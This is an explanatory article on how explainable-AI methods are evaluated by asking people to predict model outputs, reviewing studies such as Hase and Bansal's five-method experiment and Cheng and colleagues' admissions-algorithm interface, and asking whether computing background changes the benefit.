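# Do explanations help people predict what a model will output, and does computing background matter?

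## Testing an explanation by asking people to predict the model

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research on making model outputs understandable to people. Many models are black boxes, meaning that their users see the inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. A loan officer may learn that a model rejected an application but not why. The engineers who built the model may not know either, because it computes with thousands or billions of numbers that mean little individually. Researchers have developed methods that generate explanations, such as a list of the facts about the applicant that most affected the decision, or a few sentences of reasons in plain English.

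To test whether these explanations help, researchers often ask people to predict what a model will output, with and without explanations, and compare the results. The participants differ a good deal in how much they know about programming or machine learning, which raises the question of whether an explanation that helps a programmer also helps someone who has never written code.

### Why prediction

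Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made the case for testing explanations by asking people to predict the model's output. They argued that ordinary testing leaves gaps, because nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail or write a definition of fair lending that covers every case. Explanations can help reveal those gaps, but only if the person reading them learns something about the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly took this for granted, on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it".

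One experiment they proposed gives people an input and an explanation and asks them to say what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". This test is appealing because each prediction has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict its outputs, including its mistakes, which matter most to someone who has to decide when to overrule it.

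Many studies ask people for their opinions instead of asking them to predict the model. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of experiments, lists ratings of understanding, trust, satisfaction, usefulness and willingness to recommend the system to others. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), separate groups received different kinds of explanation or none, then rated their agreement with statements about satisfaction and trust on a five-point scale. People given causal explanations were less satisfied than people given no explanation. This matters to a designer who wants people to keep using a system, but satisfaction scores don't measure how much people learned.

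People can feel that an explanation helped them without performing much better when tested. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to yes/no questions, first without and then with the model's own explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people were satisfied with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful, and that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores. That test covered concepts that an automated adviser was teaching, not the adviser's own outputs. One likely cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to overrate how well they understand something until they have to use that understanding. *Towards Human-centered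 Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently rate their understanding lower after they have had to apply it.

Prediction tests also don't show whether explanations improve real decisions. For example, a loan officer's getting better at predicting the model does not show that the officer makes better loans. Doshi-Velez and Kim classed prediction tests as simplified tasks that can be run cheaply with lay participants, and distinguished them from experiments on the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite earlier work in which results on proxy tasks, the simplified stand-ins for a real decision, did not predict results on the decision itself.

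### Two simulation tasks and one score

For example, a hypothetical model could read three facts about a loan applicant (income, existing debt and years in the current job) and output "approve" or "reject".

In forward simulation, a participant looks at a new loan application and predicts the model's output. Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 a year, owes 9,000 and has held the same job for two years. If the model outputs "reject", the correct prediction is "reject", even if this applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

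In counterfactual simulation, the participant already knows that the model rejected this application. The experimenter lowers the debt from 9,000 to 4,000, changes nothing else, and asks what the model will output now. This tests whether the participant knows which facts the output depends on and roughly how much each one must change before the output changes.

Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulation" in different ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally asked participants to find a change that would produce a desired output. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did the same in *Rules or Weights?*, where participants moved a slider for one attribute until they believed the output would flip. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead had participants predict the output for an input that had already been edited, because this is easier to run at scale than collecting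 people's own edits. Hong and Roth also used this format.

A participant's simulation accuracy is the share of their predictions that match the model's actual outputs. Explanation benefit is simulation accuracy with explanations minus simulation accuracy without them. If a participant correctly predicts a loan model's output on 11 of 20 applications without explanations and on 13 of 20 with them, accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, a benefit of 10 percentage points. For one person, two extra correct predictions could easily be luck, so experiments pool results from many people and many items. The benefit can be negative if explanations lead people away from predictions they would otherwise have got right.

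A prediction score depends on which questions are counted. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge whether a language model's explanation of one answer logically settles its answer to a changed question, and scored only the questions that it did settle. In one of their examples, the model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because humans live about 80 years on average. A changed question about tortoises, which is not an example from the paper, would be excluded because that explanation doesn't settle the answer. An explanation can score well on this measure even if it doesn't settle the answer for most inputs, so the score is not comparable with accuracy over every item in a test.

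### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For the rejected loan, the numbers might be −0.5 for debt, +0.2 for income and +0.1 for years in job. LIME, a common method, computes these numbers by generating many slightly altered versions of the input, running the black-box model on each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, another common method, takes the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, and divides it among the features according to how much each one changes the output when added to different combinations of the others.

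A heatmap is a feature attribution drawn as colour over an image, a text or a curve. In a photograph classified as "dog", strong colour over the ears would mean that those pixels had a large influence on the output. The heatmap doesn't show the numbers, so the reader has to judge from position and shade.

Rules link conditions to an output, such as "if debt is above 8,000 and income is below 35,000, the output is 'reject'." The Anchor method searches for a short set of conditions under which the output will very probably stay the same. Such a rule does not cover applicants who do not meet the conditions.

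A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. Researchers often fit a small tree to approximate a black-box model's outputs. The tree covers every applicant, whereas a LIME explanation covers only one, but the tree's output will sometimes differ from the model's.

Prototypes are known cases that resemble the new one. The explanation for the rejected applicant would be a similar earlier applicant, perhaps with a note of the features that make the two alike. In Hase and Bansal's version, the model also uses prototypes to produce its output, giving each new case the class of the nearest prototype.

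A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Hong and Roth collected two kinds: step-by-step reasoning written before the answer and a justification written after it. Neither is guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer, but a reader may still find it useful for predicting the model's next answer.

These formats differ in what they require of a reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the user's expertise among the factors likely to determine which explanations work. Hase and Bansal admitted only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because some of their explanations depend on ideas such as conditional probability.

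### A baseline without explanations

To tell whether explanations help, accuracy with them has to be compared with accuracy without them. In Hong and Roth's experiment, some of the changed questions differed from the original only in a quantity word, such as "some" in place of "all". Participants predicted the model correctly on 84% of these after reading a self-explanation and on 82% without one. When a changed question is close to the original, people can guess that the answer will stay the same, and many did.

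A fair baseline removes the explanations and keeps everything else the same. If people who receive explanations also see twenty examples of the model's outputs, people in the baseline need to see the same twenty, because examples alone teach people a good deal about a model. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had included this control.

### Separate groups, or the same people twice

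Researchers can obtain the baseline by putting different people in each condition. In an online study by Spillner and colleagues, participants used advice from an AI system to judge whether university students would drop out. 72 people received the advice with no explanation, and 211 others received it with one of three kinds. The study measured the quality of people's decisions, not their predictions of the system, but the same design works for testing predictions. Because each person takes part in only one condition, practice in one condition can't improve their performance in another. However, in a small study, chance may put more of the quick or technically trained participants into one group, and the difference between the groups will then partly reflect who was in them.

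Testing the same people twice removes that problem, since each participant serves as their own comparison, but it introduces a practice effect. People tend to do better the second time because they have got used to the task, thought longer about the items or worked out more of the pattern. Hase and Bansal used this design. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations, made predictions, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted the same items again. They argued that any improvement must come from the explanations. But participants had also studied the examples and attempted the items a second time, and no group did both rounds without explanations to show how much the repetition helped.

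A comparison group that repeats the test without explanations shows how much of the improvement comes from practice. Suppose people who receive explanations in the second round improve from 55% to 65%, while people who never receive them improve from 55% to 61%. Practice then accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points, and the explanations account for the other 4. Giving half the participants the explanations in the first round instead is a weaker fix, because they can still use what they learned from them in the second.

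### When an explanation gives the answer away

Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward task shows people an input and an explanation, and asks them to predict the model's output. With many explanation methods this is trivial because the explanation reveals the output. This problem is called answer leakage, and it means that a correct prediction shows only that the participant read the explanation. For example, the LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal showed participants included the sum of the weights and the predicted output. In the loan example, the weights −0.5, +0.2 and +0.1 add up to −0.2, so a participant who has noticed that negative totals go with rejections can predict a rejection from the total alone.

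Explanations in words also leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to guess the answer from an explanation alone, without the question. It succeeded for about 85% of human-written explanations in a set of commonsense questions, and for about 97% in a set of sentence pairs where the task is to say how the two sentences relate. Leaking is a fault in the measurement, but they did not regard it as a fault in the explanation, since a good reason often names its conclusion.

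The most thorough precaution is to show explanations only while people are learning about the model and withhold them during the test, as in Hase and Bansal's forward task. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, did the same with small "student" models instead of people. They warned that if explanations are available during the test, a program rewarded for helping a reader predict could end up producing a full stop for every positive case and a comma for every negative one. With human learners, withholding explanations makes the test depend on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned until the prediction round, so a low score may reflect poor memory as much as a poor explanation.

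Other researchers leave the explanation on the screen but remove the part that reveals the prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed participants the weight for each attribute but hid the total and the resulting prediction. For decision trees, they left the path for the current case unmarked. A careful participant could still work out the answer from what remained, so high accuracy under these conditions shows that people can apply the explanation but is weaker evidence of what they would know without it.

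Counterfactual simulation avoids the most direct leak by its construction, because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output the participant already has.

A further option is to correct for leakage afterwards. Hase and colleagues sort the items by whether the explanation leaks, compute the benefit in each set, and take the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ (benefit on leaking items + benefit on non-leaking items)

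LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. If 90 items have leaking explanations and a benefit of 30 points, and 10 items have non-leaking explanations and no benefit, the ordinary benefit is 27 points. The LAS is 15, the average of the two groups' benefits. The adjustment reduces the influence of the leaking items, but the sizeable gain that remains comes entirely from them. Pruthi and colleagues raised this objection in general terms, saying it was unclear how averaging solves the problem when trivial explanations leak the answer.

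People may also not read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. The researchers conceded that they had hidden it too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the system's advice matched what everyone had already chosen. But in nearly 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. When a study finds no benefit, the explanation may have been uninformative, or people may have skipped it.

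### Predicting the truth instead of the model

Suppose the loan model is right about 90% of applicants, and a participant can tell who will repay. She ignores the model and answers "approve" for those who will repay and "reject" for the rest. Her predictions match the model's outputs 90% of the time, though she understands nothing about the model. This is the true-label confound, where the "true label" is the correct answer for an item, as opposed to the model's answer. It also leaves explanations little room to improve her predictions, since her score can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

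The usual solution is to choose test items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The expert judge then scores 50%, which is chance. Hase and Bansal balanced their items this way, used equal numbers of each kind of right and wrong output, and checked beforehand that participants understood the arrangement. For the counterfactual task, they kept the model's output the same after the edit in half the cases, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%. Because balanced items misrepresent how often the model errs in ordinary use, scores on them are useful for comparing conditions but are a poor estimate of how often people would predict the model correctly at work.

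Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined the confound with simulated users, which are language models standing in for human participants. When items are balanced so that the model is right on half of them, a user who always gives the true label should score 0.5. Several simulated users scored above 0.7 on some datasets without seeing any explanations or examples of the model's outputs. Even with a perfect score on the items the model got right, a user must match at least 40% of the model's errors to reach 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Evidently, another reader of the same text would make some of the same mistakes, and balancing the items cannot remove that overlap. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra model errors in the test, and tasks that a simulated user cannot easily solve from its training.

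Explanations can add to this confound by helping people find the true answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth (2026), a simulated user predicted how language models would answer questions about a passage. Reading one model's step-by-step reasoning improved the user's predictions of that model by 24.0 percentage points, and of other models by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question rather than anything specific to the model.

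Some experimenters try to keep participants' own knowledge out of the test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, whose material included mushrooms, replaced "poisonous" and "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". But when names are hidden, an explanation can raise scores just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only revealed which real category each neutral label stood for, and with simulated users it outscored every genuine method they compared. Hong and Roth instead told the people in their study to predict the "robot's" answer and not to give their own. When Poché and colleagues gave simulated users a similar instruction, scores generally fell.

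## Five explanation methods tested on students with computing or statistics training

Hase and Bansal presented their experiment at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. They compared five explanation methods on two kinds of data, using both forward and counterfactual simulation. Two of the twenty changes in accuracy they reported were statistically distinguishable from zero.

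### The participants

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took part in person and earned 15 dollars an hour. Hase and Bansal wanted people who could handle the probabilities in the explanations. For example, an Anchor rule lists words that make a certain output very probable. It doesn't show what happens when those words are missing, and someone who has never studied probability could easily assume that the output would then change.

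Participants had a short lesson on the task and their explanation method, then took a quiz. Two scored too low to continue. Hase and Bansal discarded the answers of a third, who had finished extremely quickly, which left 29 people. Ten took the test again with a new method and a new kind of data, making 39 tests in all.

The ten conditions covered every pairing of a method with a kind of data. Hase and Bansal assigned people at random until every condition had at least three full tests, then gave everyone else the method that combined the others. Some people left early, so the analysis covers only the items that a participant answered in both rounds. This came to 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test.

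### The two models

One model classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. Hase and Bansal trained it on 70% of 10,662 review excerpts, and it classified 80.9% of the excerpts set aside for testing correctly. The other model used facts about a person, such as age and education, to classify their income as above or below $50,000 a year. Its data covered 15,682 people, and its accuracy was 83.5%. Both were small neural networks of a kind used before large language models, and neither could explain its predictions in words.

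### What each explanation contained

LIME's explanations listed the five most influential words or facts with their weights, a baseline value and the total. One review called a film a "cynical and serious look at teenage boys", and the model classified it as negative, although the reviewer had liked the film. The baseline was 0.54. LIME gave "look" a weight of +0.15, "best" +0.10, "teenagers" −0.08, "they" −0.12 and "cynical" −0.18. These weights sum to −0.13, and adding that to the baseline gives a total of 0.41. The total is an estimate of the probability that the model outputs "positive", so a total below 0.5 means "negative".

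Anchor's rules were short lists of words or facts. The model classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule for it contained only the word "bittersweet".

For the prototype method, Hase and Bansal built a separate neural network that represents every input as a point in a space, where inputs that the network treats as alike lie close together. It stores some training examples as prototypes, 40 for each class of review and 20 for each class of income. The score of a class depends on its nearest prototype:

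score of a class = e^(−d²)

Here d is the distance from the new input to that prototype. The score is 1 if the two points coincide, about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.02 at a distance of 2. The network outputs the class with the higher score. Participants saw this score, the nearest prototype and up to six words or facts that contributed most to the resemblance. LIME, Anchor and the decision-boundary method work with any black-box model, but this network makes its own classifications, so it cannot explain a model that someone else has built.

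A decision-boundary explanation shows a small set of edits that would change the output. The program generated 10,000 altered versions of the input, kept those that received the opposite output, and chose the one with the fewest edits. For the "bittersweet" review, it changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique". Participants saw the edits one at a time, and after each edit they saw the gap between the model's positive and negative scores.

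The composite method combined all four explanations. To save space, it showed the set of edits that changed the output but not the intermediate steps. Hase and Bansal also rebuilt the prototype network on top of the original model's internal layers so that the similar cases would reflect how that model represented its inputs.

### One participant's two tests

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, a participant assigned to LIME and movie reviews reads 16 excerpts with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicts the outputs for 32 new excerpts, or 16 if she is short of time. She then rereads the 16 examples, now with LIME's words and weights, and predicts the outputs for the same new excerpts again. If "cynical" had a large negative weight in one of the examples, that helps her only if she remembers it and sees "cynical" or a similar word in the test.

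In the counterfactual test, a participant sees an excerpt with its true label and the model's output, next to an edited version of the same excerpt. She predicts the model's output for the edited version of each of 32 pairs. The second round repeats the pairs and adds a LIME explanation of the output for each original excerpt. She can look at the explanation while she answers, so this test relies much less on her memory.

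A program made the edits. In the reviews, it replaced usually no more than five words with words that occur in similar contexts. In the income data, it changed one to three facts at random. Some of the edited reviews contained sentences nobody would write. The "bittersweet" review became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal kept such items because they wanted to test people's understanding of all the model's behaviour, including its outputs for unnatural text.

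To deal with the true-label confound, they balanced each set of 32 excerpts across correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative outputs, with eight of each. Half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the model's output. Everyone working with the same kind of data received the same items, so the items were no easier for one explanation method than for another.

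### Changes in accuracy

The table gives the change from the first round to the second in percentage points, followed by the margin of the 95% confidence interval. For example, LIME's change for reviews is +0.99, with an interval from −8.59 to +10.57.

| Method | Reviews, both tests | Incomes, both tests | Forward test, both kinds of data | Counterfactual test, both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
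| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |
| Average accuracy in the first round | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |

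Only the two results in bold have intervals that exclude zero. With LIME, accuracy on the income data rose from 70.7% to 82.0%, with an interval for the gain of about 2 to 20 points. With prototypes, accuracy in the counterfactual test rose from 63.1% to 72.7%, with an interval of about 1 to 18 points. Either gain could therefore be too small to matter in practice or large enough to make explanations very useful.

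The other eighteen intervals include zero, but sixteen of them also include a gain of 10 points, so the results don't show that the other explanations had no effect. Hase and Bansal wrote that some of the methods may help and that they had not measured the effects precisely enough to tell.

The first two columns of changes combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation on the income data, but they reported only one combined figure for the two tests. That figure could come from similar gains in both tests or from a large gain in one and hardly any in the other. They also concluded that prototypes help with counterfactual questions about both reviews and incomes, but the figure for those questions combines the two kinds of data.

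LIME may have worked better on incomes because the data records the same few facts about every person. A participant who learns that a certain level of education counts towards a high income can apply this to the next person. Each review has different words, so knowing the weight of "cynical" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain it. In their conference slides, Hase and Bansal suggested that individual words are probably a poor choice of features for explaining a text model. The highest average accuracy for any method on reviews was 66.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

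Prototypes appeared to help only in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggested that a similar case may be useful only when people can see it next to the input. The composite explanation included LIME's weights but hardly changed accuracy on the income data. People may have got less from each explanation when they had four to read, although the intervals for LIME alone and for the composite overlap considerably.

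### Two edited reviews

Two items from the counterfactual test show how an explanation can help or mislead. In the first, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model classified both as positive. Of the six participants who saw this item with either LIME or prototypes, three were right in the first round and five in the second.

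LIME's explanation showed that "funny" and "moment" pushed the output towards positive, and both words remained after the edit. "Sucks" had a weight of −0.23, but its replacement, "bothers", was also negative, so a reader could reasonably expect the output to stay the same. The prototype was a review saying that another film "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". The edited review had the same pattern of a complaint followed by mild praise.

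The second item was the "bittersweet" review. The model classified the original as positive and the edited version as negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants had seen explanations, and no method improved on the first round. LIME gave each of its five words a weight smaller than 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. The edit replaced three of those words, so the weights wrongly suggested that replacing them would make little difference.

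Anchor's rule was that the output would probably stay positive if the review contained "bittersweet". Since the edit removed that word, the rule no longer applied. A participant who misread the rule to mean that the output was positive only because of "bittersweet" would have correctly predicted a change. Hase and Bansal hoped to avoid this kind of mistake by requiring a quantitative course. They concluded from this item that explanations need to distinguish between conditions that are enough to produce an output and conditions that the output requires.

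### Ratings of explanation quality

Participants rated each explanation they saw from 1 to 7 on the question, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to rate the reasons each explanation gave, whether or not the model's output was correct. Participants seem to have done so, since their ratings were only slightly higher when the model was right, and the differences were not statistically significant.

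LIME received the highest average ratings, 4.78 on reviews and 5.36 on incomes. The composite explanations also scored well, at 4.47 and 5.10, although they produced no clear gain in accuracy. Prototypes produced the largest gain in the counterfactual test but received the lowest average rating on incomes, 4.20.

Hase and Bansal tested whether a participant's rating of an explanation predicted a correct answer. They used the second round of the counterfactual test, in which participants rated an explanation and answered a question about the same item. Across 640 pairs of ratings and answers for reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. For incomes, with 515 pairs, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so there was no evidence that people answered better when they thought an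 explanation was good.

In a later talk, *Explainable Machine Learning in NLP*, Hase said that people had not even realised the methods weren't helping. The data don't support such a strong statement. If each extra rating point added 5 percentage points of accuracy, accuracy would be roughly 15 points higher for an explanation rated 7 than for one rated 4, and ratings would be quite informative. The original paper was more careful and acknowledged that it had not shown ratings and accuracy to be unrelated.

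### Small groups, two rounds and twenty comparisons

The LIME gain on incomes comes from 179 responses. A participant who completed both tests at full length answered 64 items in each round, so this is slightly fewer than three such people would have produced. Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and records how much the result varies. They drew participants as well as items, because several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. This is the right approach, but with only three or four people to draw from, the bootstrap can make a result look more certain than it is.

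The gains for LIME on incomes and for prototypes in the counterfactual test could also be false positives, because the study made twenty comparisons. Hase and Bansal counted a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if explanations had no effect, was below 0.05. At that threshold, twenty comparisons would produce one false positive on average even if none of the explanations had any effect. The two gains had p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. Neither passes the Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and so lowers the threshold to 0.0025. The correction is stricter than necessary here because the comparisons reuse the same responses, but the two gains still seem promising rather than established.

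Practice may also account for part of any gain. It seems to have added little in the forward test, since scores fell for three of the five methods and the average change was only 0.2 points. In the counterfactual test, scores rose for all five methods, by about 6 points on average. Explanations could have helped because people were able to consult them while answering, or people could have done better because they were seeing the edited items a second time. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell which effect caused the gain.

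The order of the tests could also have had the opposite effect, making the measured gain on the counterfactual test too small. Participants who took the forward test first had already studied 16 explanations when they started the counterfactual test. If they had learned something from them, their scores in the first counterfactual round would be higher than a true baseline.

Hase and Bansal also considered whether chance had distorted the results, since people who do badly in a first round through bad luck tend to improve in the second without help. But the largest gains came from conditions that started above the average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it.

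Other researchers have since used the two-round procedure, including Hong and Roth in their work on self-explanations. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) used it with 36 computer science students, who predicted whether a detector would classify a text as written by a person or by ChatGPT. With LIME, their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4%, while the changes with Anchor and SHAP were small and not significant. Yet the students rated LIME the most useful of the three. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure makes it hard to separate the effect of explanations from that of growing familiarity with the texts. But familiarity should improve accuracy, so it probably doesn't explain the drop with LIME.

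### Why the sample cannot show whether training matters

Hase and Bansal tested only students who had taken a computing or statistics course, so their data cannot show whether training changes the benefit of explanations. Even if LIME adds 11 points for these students, it might add nothing for people without that training, because they cannot make sense of the weights. It might also add the same 11 points, because seeing that a positive number favours a high income takes no special training.

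Students could also meet Hase and Bansal's entry requirement with only a statistics course. Someone who qualified that way might never have written a program, so the sample may have included people with and without a computing background. Hase and Bansal did not compare these two groups, and 29 people spread over ten conditions would have been too few for a useful comparison.

These students had relevant training and had passed a quiz on their explanation method, so when an explanation failed to help them, it was probably not because they didn't know how to read it. A later experiment with a fake-review detector found no benefit among lay participants either, but it used a different model and different texts, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of training.

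Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, ran the forward test on a more varied group of 241 students, professors and other staff at their university. The model had to recognise reviews that were not about chocolate bars. Participants studied 20 examples and predicted the model's output for 10 new ones, before and after seeing one of three kinds of explanation. None of the three clearly helped, with average changes between −3.4 and +0.4 points.

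Participants from technical fields showed no advantage. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points among the 87 participants from engineering and architecture, by 2.7 among the 77 from social and legal sciences, and by 0.9 among the 23 from arts and humanities. The 33 natural scientists improved by 4.5 points, but their individual results varied so much that the 95% interval for this gain runs from just below zero to about 9 points.

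Field of study is a rough measure of computing background, since an architect may never have programmed and a biologist may program every day. The task was also easy without explanations, as participants predicted about 70% to 76% of the outputs correctly before seeing any. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues thought that some participants had classified the reviews by their own judgement instead of predicting the model's output. The explanations helped almost nobody, so the study is a poor test of whether technical people benefit more from them.

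## Participants who could change the input: an admissions algorithm and a fake-review detector

Hase and Bansal's participants studied examples chosen for them and couldn't edit them, for instance by deleting the word "cynical" from a review to see whether the model's output changed. Two other experiments let people change the input. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 199 people understood a university admissions algorithm. Some of them could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision, and they understood the algorithm better than those who couldn't. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 people predicted the output of a detector of fake hotel reviews and then edited the reviews. All of them could experiment with the detector, and adding explanations did not help them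 predict its output.

### An algorithm with 15 inputs

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories: strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. They invented 100 applicants to match a public university's published statistics, and two of the researchers classified each one by hand. They then trained a linear model on these judgements. The model multiplies each of an applicant's 15 attributes by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

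total = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + (weight 15 × attribute 15)

The total determines the category. The attributes included test scores, grades, application materials and three others whose names Cheng and colleagues hid from participants.

Cheng and colleagues recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four of the groups used a web page that showed an applicant's attributes and the algorithm's decision. In the interactive versions of the page, people could change any attribute and see the new decision, while in the static versions they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants.

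Each version came with or without a view of the algorithm's workings. The "white-box" pages had a bar chart with a coloured segment for each attribute's contribution to the total, and marks at the points where the decision changes. Participants could see how close an applicant was to the next category and which attributes contributed most. The "black-box" pages showed only the attributes and the decision. The static black-box page showed 20 applicants, five from each category.

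The fifth group was the control. These participants saw a list of the attributes that the algorithm considers, but no applicants and no decisions.

### Twelve questions about the algorithm

All participants answered 12 questions and could earn a bonus of up to 3 dollars for correct answers. Five of the questions were about the algorithm's decisions. In some of these, participants saw an applicant and predicted which category the algorithm would assign (forward simulation). In others, they chose which of three applicants had the best chance of admission.

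Four questions concerned changes to an application. In one, participants judged whether an applicant would gain more from raising the verbal score on the GRE, an American admissions test, from 150 to 165 or from raising the quantitative score by the same amount. This resembles counterfactual simulation, but participants compare two changes and don't have to say whether either would alter the decision. Someone who knows that the quantitative score has the larger weight can answer without knowing about the other 13 attributes.

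The remaining three questions asked whether raising an unnamed attribute would increase, decrease or not affect the applicant's chances. A correct answer about grades may show only common sense, since most people assume that better grades help, but nobody has such assumptions about "Unnamed Attribute 1". These questions made up only a quarter of the test, however, and participants could still use what they knew about university admissions on the rest.

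### Scores and time

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

Guessing would earn between 4 and 5 points if every question about changes offered two options, as the GRE question did. The control group therefore did about as well as chance, and the best group got 62.5% of the answers right.

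The static black-box page, which let people browse 20 decisions, had no statistically significant advantage over the control in Cheng and colleagues' table of results (0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.45). The table therefore doesn't support their statement that all four interfaces beat the control.

They also reported that interactive pages added two correct answers on average and that showing the workings added one. Both figures seem too high. The coefficients in their table are consistent only if the comparison group combines the control participants with the static black-box group, which lowers the baseline. In a direct comparison of the four interfaces, interactivity raised scores by 1.5 points on the white-box page and 1.8 on the black-box page. Showing the workings raised them by 0.8 points on the static page and 0.6 on the interactive one. The gains from interactivity are still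 large compared with their likely errors, but the gains from showing the workings are less certain.

People needed about twice as long with the interactive pages as with the control page. Cheng and colleagues presented the extra time as a trade-off for better understanding. Some of the improvement may come from spending longer on the problem, but the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of interactivity because no one had to spend ten minutes on a static page.

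A more serious uncertainty is what the interactive groups did in those minutes. Cheng and colleagues describe the time as spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz, which suggests that the pages stayed open during the questions. If so, a participant could have entered the applicant's details from the question and read off the decision, or tried both changes for the GRE question. Her answers would then show that she knew how to use the tool, but not what she could predict without it.

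Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, also objected that the improvement cannot be attributed to the explanations, because Cheng and colleagues did not test what people could predict beforehand. But random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and the gap of nearly three points between the control group and the best group is too large to be explained by chance. It is harder to say which part of the page produced the gap, because the control group saw neither example decisions nor explanations.

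### Education and technical literacy

Cheng and colleagues tested for moderation, which means that the size of an effect differs between groups. For example, programming experience would moderate the effect of interactive pages if they added three points for programmers and none for other people. The researchers recorded whether each participant had a bachelor's degree, and measured technical literacy by self-reported programming experience and familiarity with applications such as spam filters.

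Neither measure significantly changed the benefit of interactivity or of showing the workings, but the estimates are imprecise. The benefit of interactivity was 0.9 points smaller for graduates than for non-graduates (95% interval from about 2.2 smaller to 0.4 larger). It was 0.2 points larger for each additional point of technical literacy (interval from 0.6 smaller to 0.9 larger). The whole benefit was under two points, so a substantial difference in either direction remains possible.

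Of the 199 participants, 140 said they had little or no knowledge of algorithms, and only 14 said they had a lot. This suited Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to know what helps people without expertise, but it makes the study a weak test of whether experts benefit more. The technical literacy measure also combined programming and everyday familiarity with technology, so a frequent online shopper and an occasional programmer could receive similar scores.

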